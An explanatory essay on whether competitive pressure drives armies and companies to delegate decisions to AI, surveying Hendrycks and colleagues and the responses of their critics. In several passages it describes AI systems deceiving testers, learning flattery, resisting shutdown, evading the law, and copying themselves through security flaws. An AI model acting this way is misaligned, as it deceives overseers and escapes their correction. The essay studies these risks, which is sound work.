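# Competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI: the speed argument beyond the military

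## The military argument that the wider claim starts from

According to the speed argument, an army whose rivals use machines to decide faster must remove its own slower human decision-makers or lose. The wider version applies this reasoning to companies and governments, which also have rivals and might face the same pressure to delegate. To delegate here means to give an AI system tasks or decisions that a person used to carry out, review or approve.

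*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) presents the military and economic versions of the speed argument side by side. The paper, written at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, lists an "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe, along with malicious use, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Its chapter on the race begins with war, where the link between speed and survival is easiest to see.

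### Deciding faster than the enemy

Much of the thinking about tempo in war goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who left the Air Force as a colonel in 1975 and then spent years building a briefing of more than 300 slides. Air University Press published it two decades after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). It describes fighting as a repeating cycle of observation, orientation (making sense of what one has observed), decision and action, known as the OODA loop. A side that completes the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has understood it, so the opponent keeps responding to conditions that no longer hold. Boyd advised commanders to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time", but he also prized surprise and deception and wanted commanders to know when to slow down. He sought an advantage in adapting to change, which a machine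 lacks if it acts quickly on a wrong picture of the battlefield. Business schools now teach the loop, as war colleges do.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, distinguished three degrees of human involvement in such a loop. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. Waiting for approval slows every attack, while a veto causes no delay until somebody uses it, so an army in a hurry has reason to replace approval with a veto. But the operator also needs time to see that something is wrong. If the weapon acts sooner than that, the operator can't use the veto, which is why Human Rights Watch counted weapons under very limited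 supervision as fully autonomous.

The category depends on how an army uses a machine as well as on what the machine can do. A 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. The drones can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril advertises them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision on each target.

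American policy on autonomous weapons is looser than many officials suggest. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that the Pentagon's directive, which his former office rewrote in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not mention a human in the loop. A commander who authorises a mission beforehand can meet that standard. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a 2022 policy review promised a human in the loop for them. Horowitz's oldest example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track. Navies accepted this use of the speed argument decades ago, but it covers a narrow job. The gun defends one ship against threats at close range, after a person has turned the automatic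 mode on.

### From faster combat to absent commanders

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same logic to spread through the whole of warfare. Their section on automated warfare describes a circle:

1. Sensors flood the battlefield with information, and AI systems make sense of it faster than staff officers can. Combat speeds up.
2. People can no longer reach well-informed decisions in the time that combat leaves them.
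3. Commanders who fear falling behind hand decisions to AI systems.
4. With fewer people to wait for, combat speeds up again, which puts still more decisions out of human reach and returns commanders to step 2.

By the end of this process, people can no longer assess the battle at all and have to give up control of it. This can happen even if no commander wants it, because each is only responding to the pace the others have set.

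But handing decisions over makes sense only if the faster side tends to win. A quick system that often errs might lose to a slower, more accurate one. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond to an enemy whose machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, recalled the question in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. Scharre thinks an "arms race in speed" is a real danger. He pictures machine control spreading from missile defence over several decades, until human commanders are like coaches on the sidelines who can change the general plan but cannot step into the play. He is less sure than Hendrycks and colleagues that armies must end up there. He says the outcome will depend on what works in battle, and that human control may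 keep its value even where AI reasons better. Automation has already gone wrong even in the narrow field of air defence. In 2003, American Patriot batteries were involved in several friendly-fire incidents.

The weapons that Hendrycks and colleagues cited in 2023 support the speed argument less well than they first appear to. One was an AI pilot that beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight in 2020. Another was the Kargu-2, a drone used in Libya the same year, which they judged was probably the first fully autonomous drone in battle. Just Security reports that its maker disputes that description. Russia's V2U, fielded in February 2025, is a clearer case because it can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator. But it can also operate where jamming has cut the radio link. An army might remove the operator because the signal can't get through rather than because the operator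 is too slow, and a count of autonomous weapons includes both cases.

The same caution applies to the newest plans. The Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned forces to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 2026 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's mission is to build and field cheap unmanned systems quickly, which an army could do while a person still approved every strike. Critics at a Washington hearing in September came closer to the speed argument when they warned that AI may produce targets faster than people can check them, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A person might then still approve strikes but lack the time to judge them.

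### Automatic retaliation and the flash war

This cycle is most dangerous when the decision is whether to strike back. A 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program to detect and block cyberattacks on American infrastructure automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues note the suggestion that it might one day launch counterattacks with no human involvement. If several countries had systems that retaliated automatically, one false alarm could trigger them all.

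Their historical warning is the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty near Moscow on September 26, 1983, when the early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report the warning to his superiors, and a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he correctly treated the alarm as a malfunction. But because he was a bottleneck, the slowest stage in the process and so the one that limited its speed, a state worried about losing even minutes would have reason to remove him from it.

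Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "flash war" for what happens when all sides remove the people who could step in. An error triggers an automatic attack, which triggers an automatic reply, and the exchange escalates before anyone can stop it. They take the name from the 2010 Flash Crash, in which trading algorithms drove share prices down within minutes. One side's caution may not prevent a flash war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a human in the loop may only delay such an escalation unless there is a way to halt it on all sides.

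The chapter's military half ends with a hypothetical story about how sensible people could come to automate retaliation. Officers ask AI systems for advice, find it better than their own judgment, and give it more weight. Then a new weapon shortens the warning a country would have before an attack. Military leaders fear that a first strike could disarm them before they could decide how to respond, so they reluctantly let machines control retaliation. They know a malfunction could start a war, and each would prefer that every country automated less, but none trusts the others to hold back. One day a system strikes after a false alarm, the other side's machines respond, and the war ends before anyone understands how it began.

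In this story, the case for letting the AI systems fire depends heavily on the new weapon. Without it, the leaders could safely wait, and the systems' better advice would be a reason to listen to them but not to let them fire.

### A 10% risk against a 99% risk

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that leaders who foresee this may still go ahead, using figures chosen for illustration. In their example, a leader believes that more autonomous weapons bring a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons, possibly ending in human extinction, and that refraining brings a 99% chance of losing a war. They say a rational leader may take the 10% risk.

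Whether that is so depends on how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. If D is the badness of defeat and C the badness of catastrophe, refraining has an expected harm of 0.99 × D. Delegating has an expected harm of 0.10 × C, assuming it removes the risk of defeat entirely. The leader therefore delegates unless catastrophe is more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. A government that expects defeat to mean the massacre of its people might well put the ratio below 9.9. One that stands to lose a border province would put it far higher, so delegating would be a bad gamble for it even at these odds. The estimate of danger matters just as much. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% delegates up to a ratio of 99, so the push towards automation may come from the side that thinks catastrophe least likely.

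This calculation leaves out the rival's response. Suppose two equally strong sides each lose half the time if both keep people in charge or both delegate, but a side that delegates alone loses only 1% of the time. If a side delegates, its weapons carry an independent 10% risk of a catastrophe that would strike everyone, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% when both delegate.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
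|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps people in charge** | 50% defeat, no catastrophe | 99% defeat, 10% catastrophe |
| **Leader delegates** | 1% defeat, 10% catastrophe | 50% defeat, 19% catastrophe |

Suppose a leader considers catastrophe four times as bad as defeat, and a defeat counts as 1. If the rival holds back, the expected harm is 0.50 from keeping people in charge and 0.41 from delegating. If the rival delegates, the figures are 1.39 and 1.26. Delegating is better in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate and face an expected harm of 1.26, when they could have had 0.50 by keeping people in charge. Their advantages cancel out, so each is as likely to lose as before, and both now face the risk from two sets of weapons.

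This is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all parties worse off. Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that coordination can fail "even when everyone agrees on the problem", as the leaders in the story do. Once catastrophe is more than about 5.4 times as bad as defeat, however, neither side gains by delegating, whatever the other does. This threshold is lower than 9.9 because delegating against an equal rival improves the odds by only 49 percentage points. A leader who thinks one move further ahead therefore has less reason to delegate than the original gamble suggests.

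### What has to hold outside war

The argument carries over to companies and governments only if speed decides who wins, and even in war it does not always do so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear weapons, argues that states are less likely to automate dangerously the more they trust their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after an attack. A state that can retaliate later does not need to decide immediately. The article adds that leaders dislike limiting their own choices and that armies want reliable weapons, both of which discourage handing over a launch decision. This is a prediction, since there is little evidence yet on how armies will use AI in nuclear systems, but it identifies the source of the pressure to decide quickly, which is the fear that a state that waits will be unable to retaliate.

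The argument also depends on defeat being intolerable. A leader is tempted by the 10% gamble only if they see defeat as close to total ruin, and the temptation fades quickly as defeat becomes easier to survive. A company that loses a customer to a faster competitor can usually try to win the next one.

Finally, the argument requires that no authority can slow everyone at once. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too violently, and as Scharre told Rodriguez, war has no good equivalent. Rivals can sometimes agree on a limit on their own. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement covers only one kind of decision. Companies, by contrast, compete under governments that can bind every firm in a market with one rule, although no government has authority over the states whose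 companies compete with each other.

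## The case that competition pushes people out of decisions

Despite these differences between companies and armies, Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to remove people from business decisions much as it does from military ones. They think a failure to stop AI races is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover. Their chapter takes much of its reasoning from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a paper Hendrycks published alone three months earlier.

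The two papers describe three pressures without clearly separating them. AI may do a job more cheaply or better than people can. Business may come to move too fast for people to follow. And the AI systems that spread most widely may be the ones that leave people least control. Only the second is the speed argument, and the other two could operate in a market that never got faster. Hendrycks's earlier paper relies mostly on cost and selection, while speed matters more in the later chapter, especially in the story "Autonomous Economy".

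### Cheaper work and lapsed checks

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while its rivals use industrial ones. They expect companies to use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and act on their surroundings with little direction. An agent as capable as a person could work around the clock, and a company could run many copies of it at once.

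A company can replace its workers with AI and still have managers who make the decisions. Hendrycks's earlier paper explains how the AI might come to make those decisions too. At first, people check the AI system's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It also gives the system looser instructions. A firm that has given an AI system detailed briefs for its advertisements for a year may find it easier to ask for a new campaign based on whatever worked before. To carry out such an open-ended request, the system may need access to a bank account, control over other AI systems, or the power to hire and fire.

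A clean record is weaker grounds for dropping the checks than it seems. Suppose a check costs $50 and catches every bad decision, and an uncaught bad decision costs $10,000. Checking then saves money if more than 0.5% of decisions are bad. After 250 decisions without an error, the company can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.2%. It would need about 600 clean decisions to be as confident that the rate is below 0.5%. But a rival that stops checking after 250 saves $50 on every later decision, and it will look better managed until its first expensive mistake.

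Hendrycks and colleagues cite three industrial disasters as evidence that competition makes companies careless. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing hurried to deliver an updated airliner to compete with Airbus. It tested the new flight-control software poorly and trained pilots too little, and two crashes killed 346 people. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands after the owners cut maintenance and training as profits fell.

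In all three cases a company gave up safety to save time or money, but the cases are weak evidence about delegation. Ford and the owners of the Bhopal plant did not hand decisions to machines. Boeing's software did act on the aircraft's controls by itself, but Boeing added it in the rush to get a plane to market, not because pilots reacted too slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss disasters that happened under little competitive pressure, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, so competition is only one source of carelessness. Their AI example is more relevant. Microsoft's chief executive announced that "a race starts today" when the company launched its AI search engine in February 2023, and within weeks its chatbot had threatened users.

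### Business that moves too fast to follow

"Autonomous Economy" begins with people letting AI draft their emails. The AI does this well, so they give it more jobs and supervise it less. Companies then automate whole departments, and their rivals do the same to keep up. Up to this point, the story depends on cost and quality. Speed becomes important once companies' AI systems deal mainly with one another. They evaluate information much faster than people do, so business accelerates until people can't follow it. This gives companies a reason to remove still more people from the process, the same cycle as in automated warfare. By the end, people have lost the skills they would need to take over again, and they depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

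Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how a human step limits the gain from fast machines. If the part of a process that takes a share p of the original time is done s times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s) times faster. Suppose that a job takes ten hours of work and one hour of review, and that AI can do either 100 times faster than a person. These figures are illustrative and don't come from either paper.

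| | Work | Review | Total | Review as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People do both** | 10 hours | 1 hour | 11 hours | 9% |
| **AI works, a person reviews** | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 91% |
| **AI does both** | 0.1 hours | 0.01 hours | 0.11 hours | 9% |

Suppose a job takes ten hours of work and one hour of human review. If AI does the work in six minutes, the whole job goes ten times faster. Even a faster AI could never make it more than 11 times faster, because the hour of review would remain. The reviewer works as quickly as before but is now the bottleneck. Skipping the review would originally have saved 9% of the time, while handing it to AI now would save 90%.

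Whether the company cares about automating the review depends on how long its customers wait for the other steps. If the product then spends 100 hours on a truck, automating the review shortens the total wait by only about 1%. The pressure to replace the reviewer is strong when the other steps are already fast.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, describes how competition might push people out of decisions. In its story of a "production web", managers buy software to supervise their staff, and the software soon does most of the managers' own work. Highly automated companies negotiate and deliver faster, and they prefer to trade with one another because waiting for a partner's human signature would waste the time they had saved. A firm that kept people in charge could therefore lose business even if its products were as good and as cheap as anyone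 else's. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing supply one another in a closed loop that needs nothing from people. By the time the loop begins to use up farmland and drinking water, people depend on it too much to shut it down easily.

This account explains the speed pressure more clearly than "Autonomous Economy" does, because it gives companies a reason to avoid slow partners as well as to fear fast rivals. But according to Critch and Russell, the companies that keep their human workers fail because they cannot match the prices of automated ones, which is a disadvantage in cost rather than speed.

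In the earlier paper, Hendrycks mentions only briefly that rapid change might force people to outsource important decisions, and treats speed mainly as a general advantage of machines. Hendrycks calculates that an AI system thinking a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider its next move every second. In the later chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues apply this advantage to AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and suggest that the copies might achieve decades of progress in a few months. A laboratory that waited for a person to approve every experiment would give up much of that gain.

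### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks also argues that people could lose control through the way AI systems spread. The argument uses natural selection in a general sense: change in a population whose members vary, pass on traits and spread at different rates, whether or not they are alive. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for it, and Hendrycks thinks AI meets them all:

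1. Variation: the members of the population differ. Developers build AI systems with different abilities, goals and limits.
2. Retention: later members resemble earlier ones. Developers base new models on old ones, and rivals imitate the models that succeed.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others. The fitness of an AI system or design is how widely people or other systems copy it, imitate it or keep it in use.

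According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this process is already happening with recommendation algorithms. Social media companies keep and refine the algorithms that hold users' attention and discard those that don't, so addictive designs spread even if they make users worse off.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 describes such changes without mentioning genes or organisms:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

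Here z is the amount of a trait in one variant, Z is the population average, and ΔZ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next. A variant's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves, and W is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if variants with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Dividing it by W gives the effect of selection. In the last term, Δz is the difference in the trait between a variant and its copies, and E means the average over the population. This term covers changes during copying, for example when a developer retrains a model.

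Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate selection with two rules a company might give an AI system. A system told to "never break the law" has fewer options than one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The evasive system can therefore outcompete the law-abiding one where fines are low or detection is unlikely.

Even a small advantage can have a large effect over many rounds. Suppose evasive and law-abiding systems each start as half the population, and use invented growth rates of 12% a round for evasive systems and 10% for law-abiding ones. If z is 1 for an evasive system and 0 for a law-abiding one, Z is the evasive share. In the first round the covariance is 0.005 and W is 1.11, so the evasive share rises from 50% to about 50.45%. After 100 rounds, evasive systems outnumber law-abiding ones by (1.12 / 1.10)^100, or about six to one, and make up about 86% of the population.

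This takes a century if each round is a yearly product release, and a little over eight years if each is a monthly update. Hendrycks expects that AI systems will eventually change themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, which would leave people almost no time to notice.

The example sets the last term of the equation to zero by assuming that every copy keeps its rule. If people found and corrected more than about 1.8% of the evasive systems each round, the evasive share would fall. Fines that cut the growth of evasive systems by more than two percentage points would have the same effect. Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore does not determine how strong selection is or which traits it favours. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection is an open question, but expects it to be high if AI systems are numerous and varied, adapt quickly and face strong competition. Correction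 might fail if a system behaved well only while people were testing it, much as Volkswagen's software reduced its cars' emissions during official tests.

Hendrycks concludes that selection will favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI system's influence at the expense of people, with or without intent. This definition is broad enough to include an AI system that takes over someone's job, so it is easy to show that competition favours some selfish behaviour. But power looms also took people's jobs, and they couldn't deceive their owners. The case for danger depends on narrower traits, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. Hendrycks gives a reason to expect resistance to shutdown. A company is more likely to keep a system that is deeply involved in its daily operations than one it can easily switch off.

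Selection can also produce cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that it would extend to people. AI systems could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Animals often help their relatives, and AI systems are more like one another than like us. Animals also return favours, but this makes sense only while the other side has something to offer. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't, but a group of very capable AI systems might do better without people.

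### Who does the selecting

People decide which AI systems to build and buy, so they might remove dangerous traits as breeders do when they domesticate animals. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people have only nominal influence over the selection, because a developer may want the safest system but has to choose one that can compete.

The main evidence comes from two AI companies. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that intended to operate without needing a financial return. In 2019 it adopted a "capped-profit" structure because it needed capital to keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded employees later left and founded Anthropic, which concentrated on safety research at first but came to accept the "necessity of commercialization". These examples are more relevant than the Pinto because both organisations originally put something else ahead of profit. They show that the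 need for money can change a company's plans, but not that it determines the traits of the company's AI systems.

The history of AI provides some evidence that developers will accept less transparency in exchange for more capability. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers preferred the method behind AlphaZero, which Hendrycks contrasts with Deep Blue. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and could learn other games too, but people could no longer easily see why it chose a move.

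In an appendix to the earlier paper, Hendrycks goes further and treats any choice people make to keep an AI system competitive as natural selection. That would cover nearly all commercial AI development, including a safety feature that a company added because customers demanded it, so natural selection in this sense does not necessarily make AI more dangerous.

### Remedies that bind every competitor

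Hendrycks and colleagues want regulation that holds all developers to a common standard, so that none can gain by neglecting safety. They also want people to stay in the loop for important decisions, especially irreversible ones. In the bottleneck example, if a rule required an hour of human review, every firm would take 1.1 hours, and none would lose customers to a rival that finished in 0.11 hours.

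A national rule of this kind would not bind a competitor abroad, so the paper also proposes international agreements that can be verified and enforced. It suggests that governments may eventually need to control general-purpose AI directly, perhaps through a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its other proposals, to document training data and to use AI to defend against cyberattacks, have less to do with delegation.

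The earlier paper adds measures aimed at the AI systems themselves. Developers could give AI systems an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and the systems could work together to restrain any that seeks too much power. Hendrycks would also withhold legal rights from AI for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems survive. But selection would favour systems that get around these safeguards, so Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures".

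### Later versions of the argument

Two years later, Hendrycks's proposals left more room for competition between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states deter one another from destabilising AI projects, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and strengthen their own competitiveness. Deterrence might stop a government from racing to build superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but it would not stop a bank from delegating its lending decisions to AI. A policy of national competitiveness might encourage the bank to do so.

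In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues broadened the economic argument under the name "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people could lose their influence without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power, because machines would become the more competitive choice in one role after another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mechanism as incentives pulling the economy, culture and the state away from what people want. This version does not need the claim that selection makes AI selfish. It also casts doubt on regulation as a remedy, because a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to serve them.

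Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, much like the one Boyd described for fighting. By this definition, a company's directors could let AI set every price and remain in control, provided they could still choose the company's aims and correct its course. They would lose control if a mistake did its damage before they could notice and respond, even if no AI system had gained control in their place. A company might therefore safely delegate many slow decisions but risk losing control by delegating only a few fast ones.

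*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. The story of the autonomous economy makes the same assumption, since its companies keep automating through mass unemployment and nobody manages to stop them. But in the early stages, people who lose their jobs can still vote, strike and sue. If they forced governments to halt the process then, the later stages would not follow.

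## The case that people can stay in charge under competition

Votes, strikes and lawsuits would slow delegation from outside the market. Several critics doubt that the market itself pushes as hard as Hendrycks thinks. Some argue that people decide which AI systems spread and will pick obedient ones, but an obedient system can still take over a person's decisions. Others argue that a company loses money on machines it can't control, which bears directly on whether it would delegate.

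### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, as dog breeding does. They object that Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), uses these conditions to show that selection will act on AI, but then predicts selfish AI from the results of blind selection in the wild, where nobody chooses which lions reproduce. People do choose which dogs to breed, and have bred many kinds for meekness and obedience. Owners often kill a dog that attacks people, or stop it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness.

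Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass the test easily, since people decide which ones to develop, release and retire. Developers also have some foresight, so if they notice signs of deceit in a system, they can discard it before it spreads. The Price equation still applies to such a population, but the covariance between selfishness and fitness could be negative.

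Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, because the traits that spread depend on what the people selecting them want. Breeders have produced fighting dogs as well as spaniels, and an army might select AI weapons for their lethality. Hendrycks replies that if removing selfish traits makes one developer's system less competitive, another developer will offer a more selfish one. And once people depend on a system, it may be too late to replace it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

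This reply is convincing only where selfishness makes an AI system more attractive to its buyer. A company might want a system that hides lawbreaking from the authorities, because the company keeps the profit, but it has no such reason to want one that hides things from the company itself. Market selection could therefore produce AI that is loyal to its owner and dangerous to everyone else.

An AI system might still fool its owner by behaving well during tests. Boudry and Friederich think this is a nearly circular explanation of where selfishness comes from, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. This objection is weaker than it seems, because selection only ever explains why a trait spreads, not how it first appears, and a selfish streak might appear by accident in training. Their other objection is harder to answer. They argue that selection could make AI systems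 selfish only if the systems grew slightly more selfish over many generations without developers ever noticing and correcting them. They do not rule out a disaster caused by deceptive AI, but they say natural selection would not be the cause.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power and money. Selection would then favour systems that resisted shutdown. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case selection would still not be blind. This preserves their point about natural selection, but people would no longer be doing the selecting.

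Breeding obedient AI does not keep people in charge of decisions, even if it works perfectly. A manager will more readily stop checking a system that has never misbehaved, so success would give companies another reason to delegate.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Hendrycks cites industrial disasters as evidence that competition erodes safety. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that became safer under competition. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Engineers came to understand aircraft better, regulators set national and international rules, and airlines had reputations to protect. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents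 and waste, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would erode safety standards. Some analysts now consider its safety rules excessive.

These histories show that safety can improve under competition, but not that competition alone would have been enough, because both industries were also regulated. Boeing's two crashes, after it hurried to match Airbus, show that competition can also make safety worse, even in aviation. Passengers hear about a plane crash immediately and know which airline to avoid, but if an AI system made slightly worse lending decisions than the people it replaced, customers might not notice for years.

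Safety is also different from human control. Handing decisions to a machine can make a process safer, and a company would then have a safety reason to delegate as well as a commercial one.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than planes and reactors in two ways. First, general-purpose AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list every danger in advance. A reactor fails in a few well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, and governments trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can monitor critical steps such as uranium enrichment. Second, engineers understand planes far better than they understand the inner workings of AI systems. To the first point, they respond that wide use means more people testing AI against more requirements. To the second, they respond that breeders succeeded without any knowledge of DNA, although they sometimes produced poisonous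 potatoes. In their view, neither difference would make selection favour selfishness.

Hendrycks accepts that developers have some economic reasons to make AI safer, but argues that the demand for performance outweighs them. Hendrycks cites the shift from Deep Blue to less transparent systems such as AlphaZero, and the release of ChatGPT. Within days, users got ChatGPT to explain how to build a bomb, although its developers had tried to prevent such answers. Boudry, however, notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and that competition to release models has given companies a reason to build better alignment tools.

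### The dispute over evolvable AI

One of the main points in a 2026 exchange in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, was how much a good score on an alignment test reveals about an AI system beyond its behavior in the test. In April the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

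Boudry describes an example of each. In Tierra, an experiment in digital evolution, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without human oversight. Systems of this kind have produced parasites and deception, though only inside closed test environments. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks an AI agent that writes code, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests the result on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think such methods are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as breeding, because people choose the tests that determine which agents reproduce.

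The biologists and Steels also criticize the comparison with farm animals. Breeding cows for milk doesn't affect farmers' ability to control them, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can act only on a chessboard, so it is weak evidence about an agent with access to a bank account.

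They also argue that there is more than one breeder. When a company publishes a model that anyone can copy and modify, other people select among the variants, and they may want systems that hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry still considers this breeding, done by many people, as with medieval crops. Their varied tastes would make it less likely that all AI systems turn out selfish in the same way. If one of them breeds a harmful system, that person's intentions are to blame. This leaves open whether any government could stop them all.

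Boudry made a shorter version of this case in a PNAS commentary in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that people's breeding of AI can go wrong because they will have to evaluate complex systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give it a billion tasks, they can expect about a thousand.

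In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people may have to judge AI from the outside and that this carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders did the same for millennia. The comparison understates the danger when many companies rely on the same AI system, because a fault in that system is present in every copy from the start, while a breeder's mistake affects only one litter at first.

The reply also cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. AI systems therefore already have the ability to leave the breeder's control, even though evolution did not produce it. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but thinks some will probably get loose eventually. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient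 AI systems hunting the feral ones. If feral systems spread faster than people could respond, this defence would itself require people to hand decisions to machines.

A ban can work only if regulators know when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a system can start new copies of itself, pass on its memory or code, vary what it passes on, face selection among the variants, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. They would forbid AI agents to acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules address runaway copying, but a company could follow all of them and still let an AI system decide whom to hire.

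### What buyers reward

In a 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model rather than an analogy with animals. He wondered why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not offered one, since biology and economics have many such models. Cowen wanted the model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and that people can give AI systems contracts that reward good work.

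Hendrycks anticipates part of the first point in his paper. An AI system can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. If people reward a system for answers they believe, it may learn to tell them what they expect to hear. Which kind spreads depends on how often people check the answers. Suppose a system gains 2 points of approval for flattery when nobody checks its answer and loses 20 when somebody does. If people check a share k of the answers, flattery raises its approval on average when 2 × (1 − k) is greater than 20 × k, or when k is below about 9%.

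In this simple model, how much a company delegates without checking determines which traits it breeds. A company that checks one answer in five selects for honesty. If competition leads it to check one in twenty, it selects for flattery, even though it wants the same thing as before. Boudry and Friederich's domestication therefore works only while people keep looking closely at what they breed, and Hendrycks expects companies to drop their checks.

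Cowen's second assumption comes from principal-agent theory, which studies how to pay someone whose effort the employer cannot fully observe. If the agent does not mind risk, the employer can charge it a fixed fee and let it keep whatever the work earns, so the agent gains from every improvement. An agent that dislikes risk would want safer pay and would work less hard, and Cowen notes that people might stop investing in AI systems that shirked altogether. But a contract can motivate an AI system only if the system wants something the contract can give or withhold. Boudry denies that present systems have such wants. If Hendrycks is right that future systems will behave as though they do, a very capable one might be able to take what it wanted without honouring the contract.

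### When poor control is bad business

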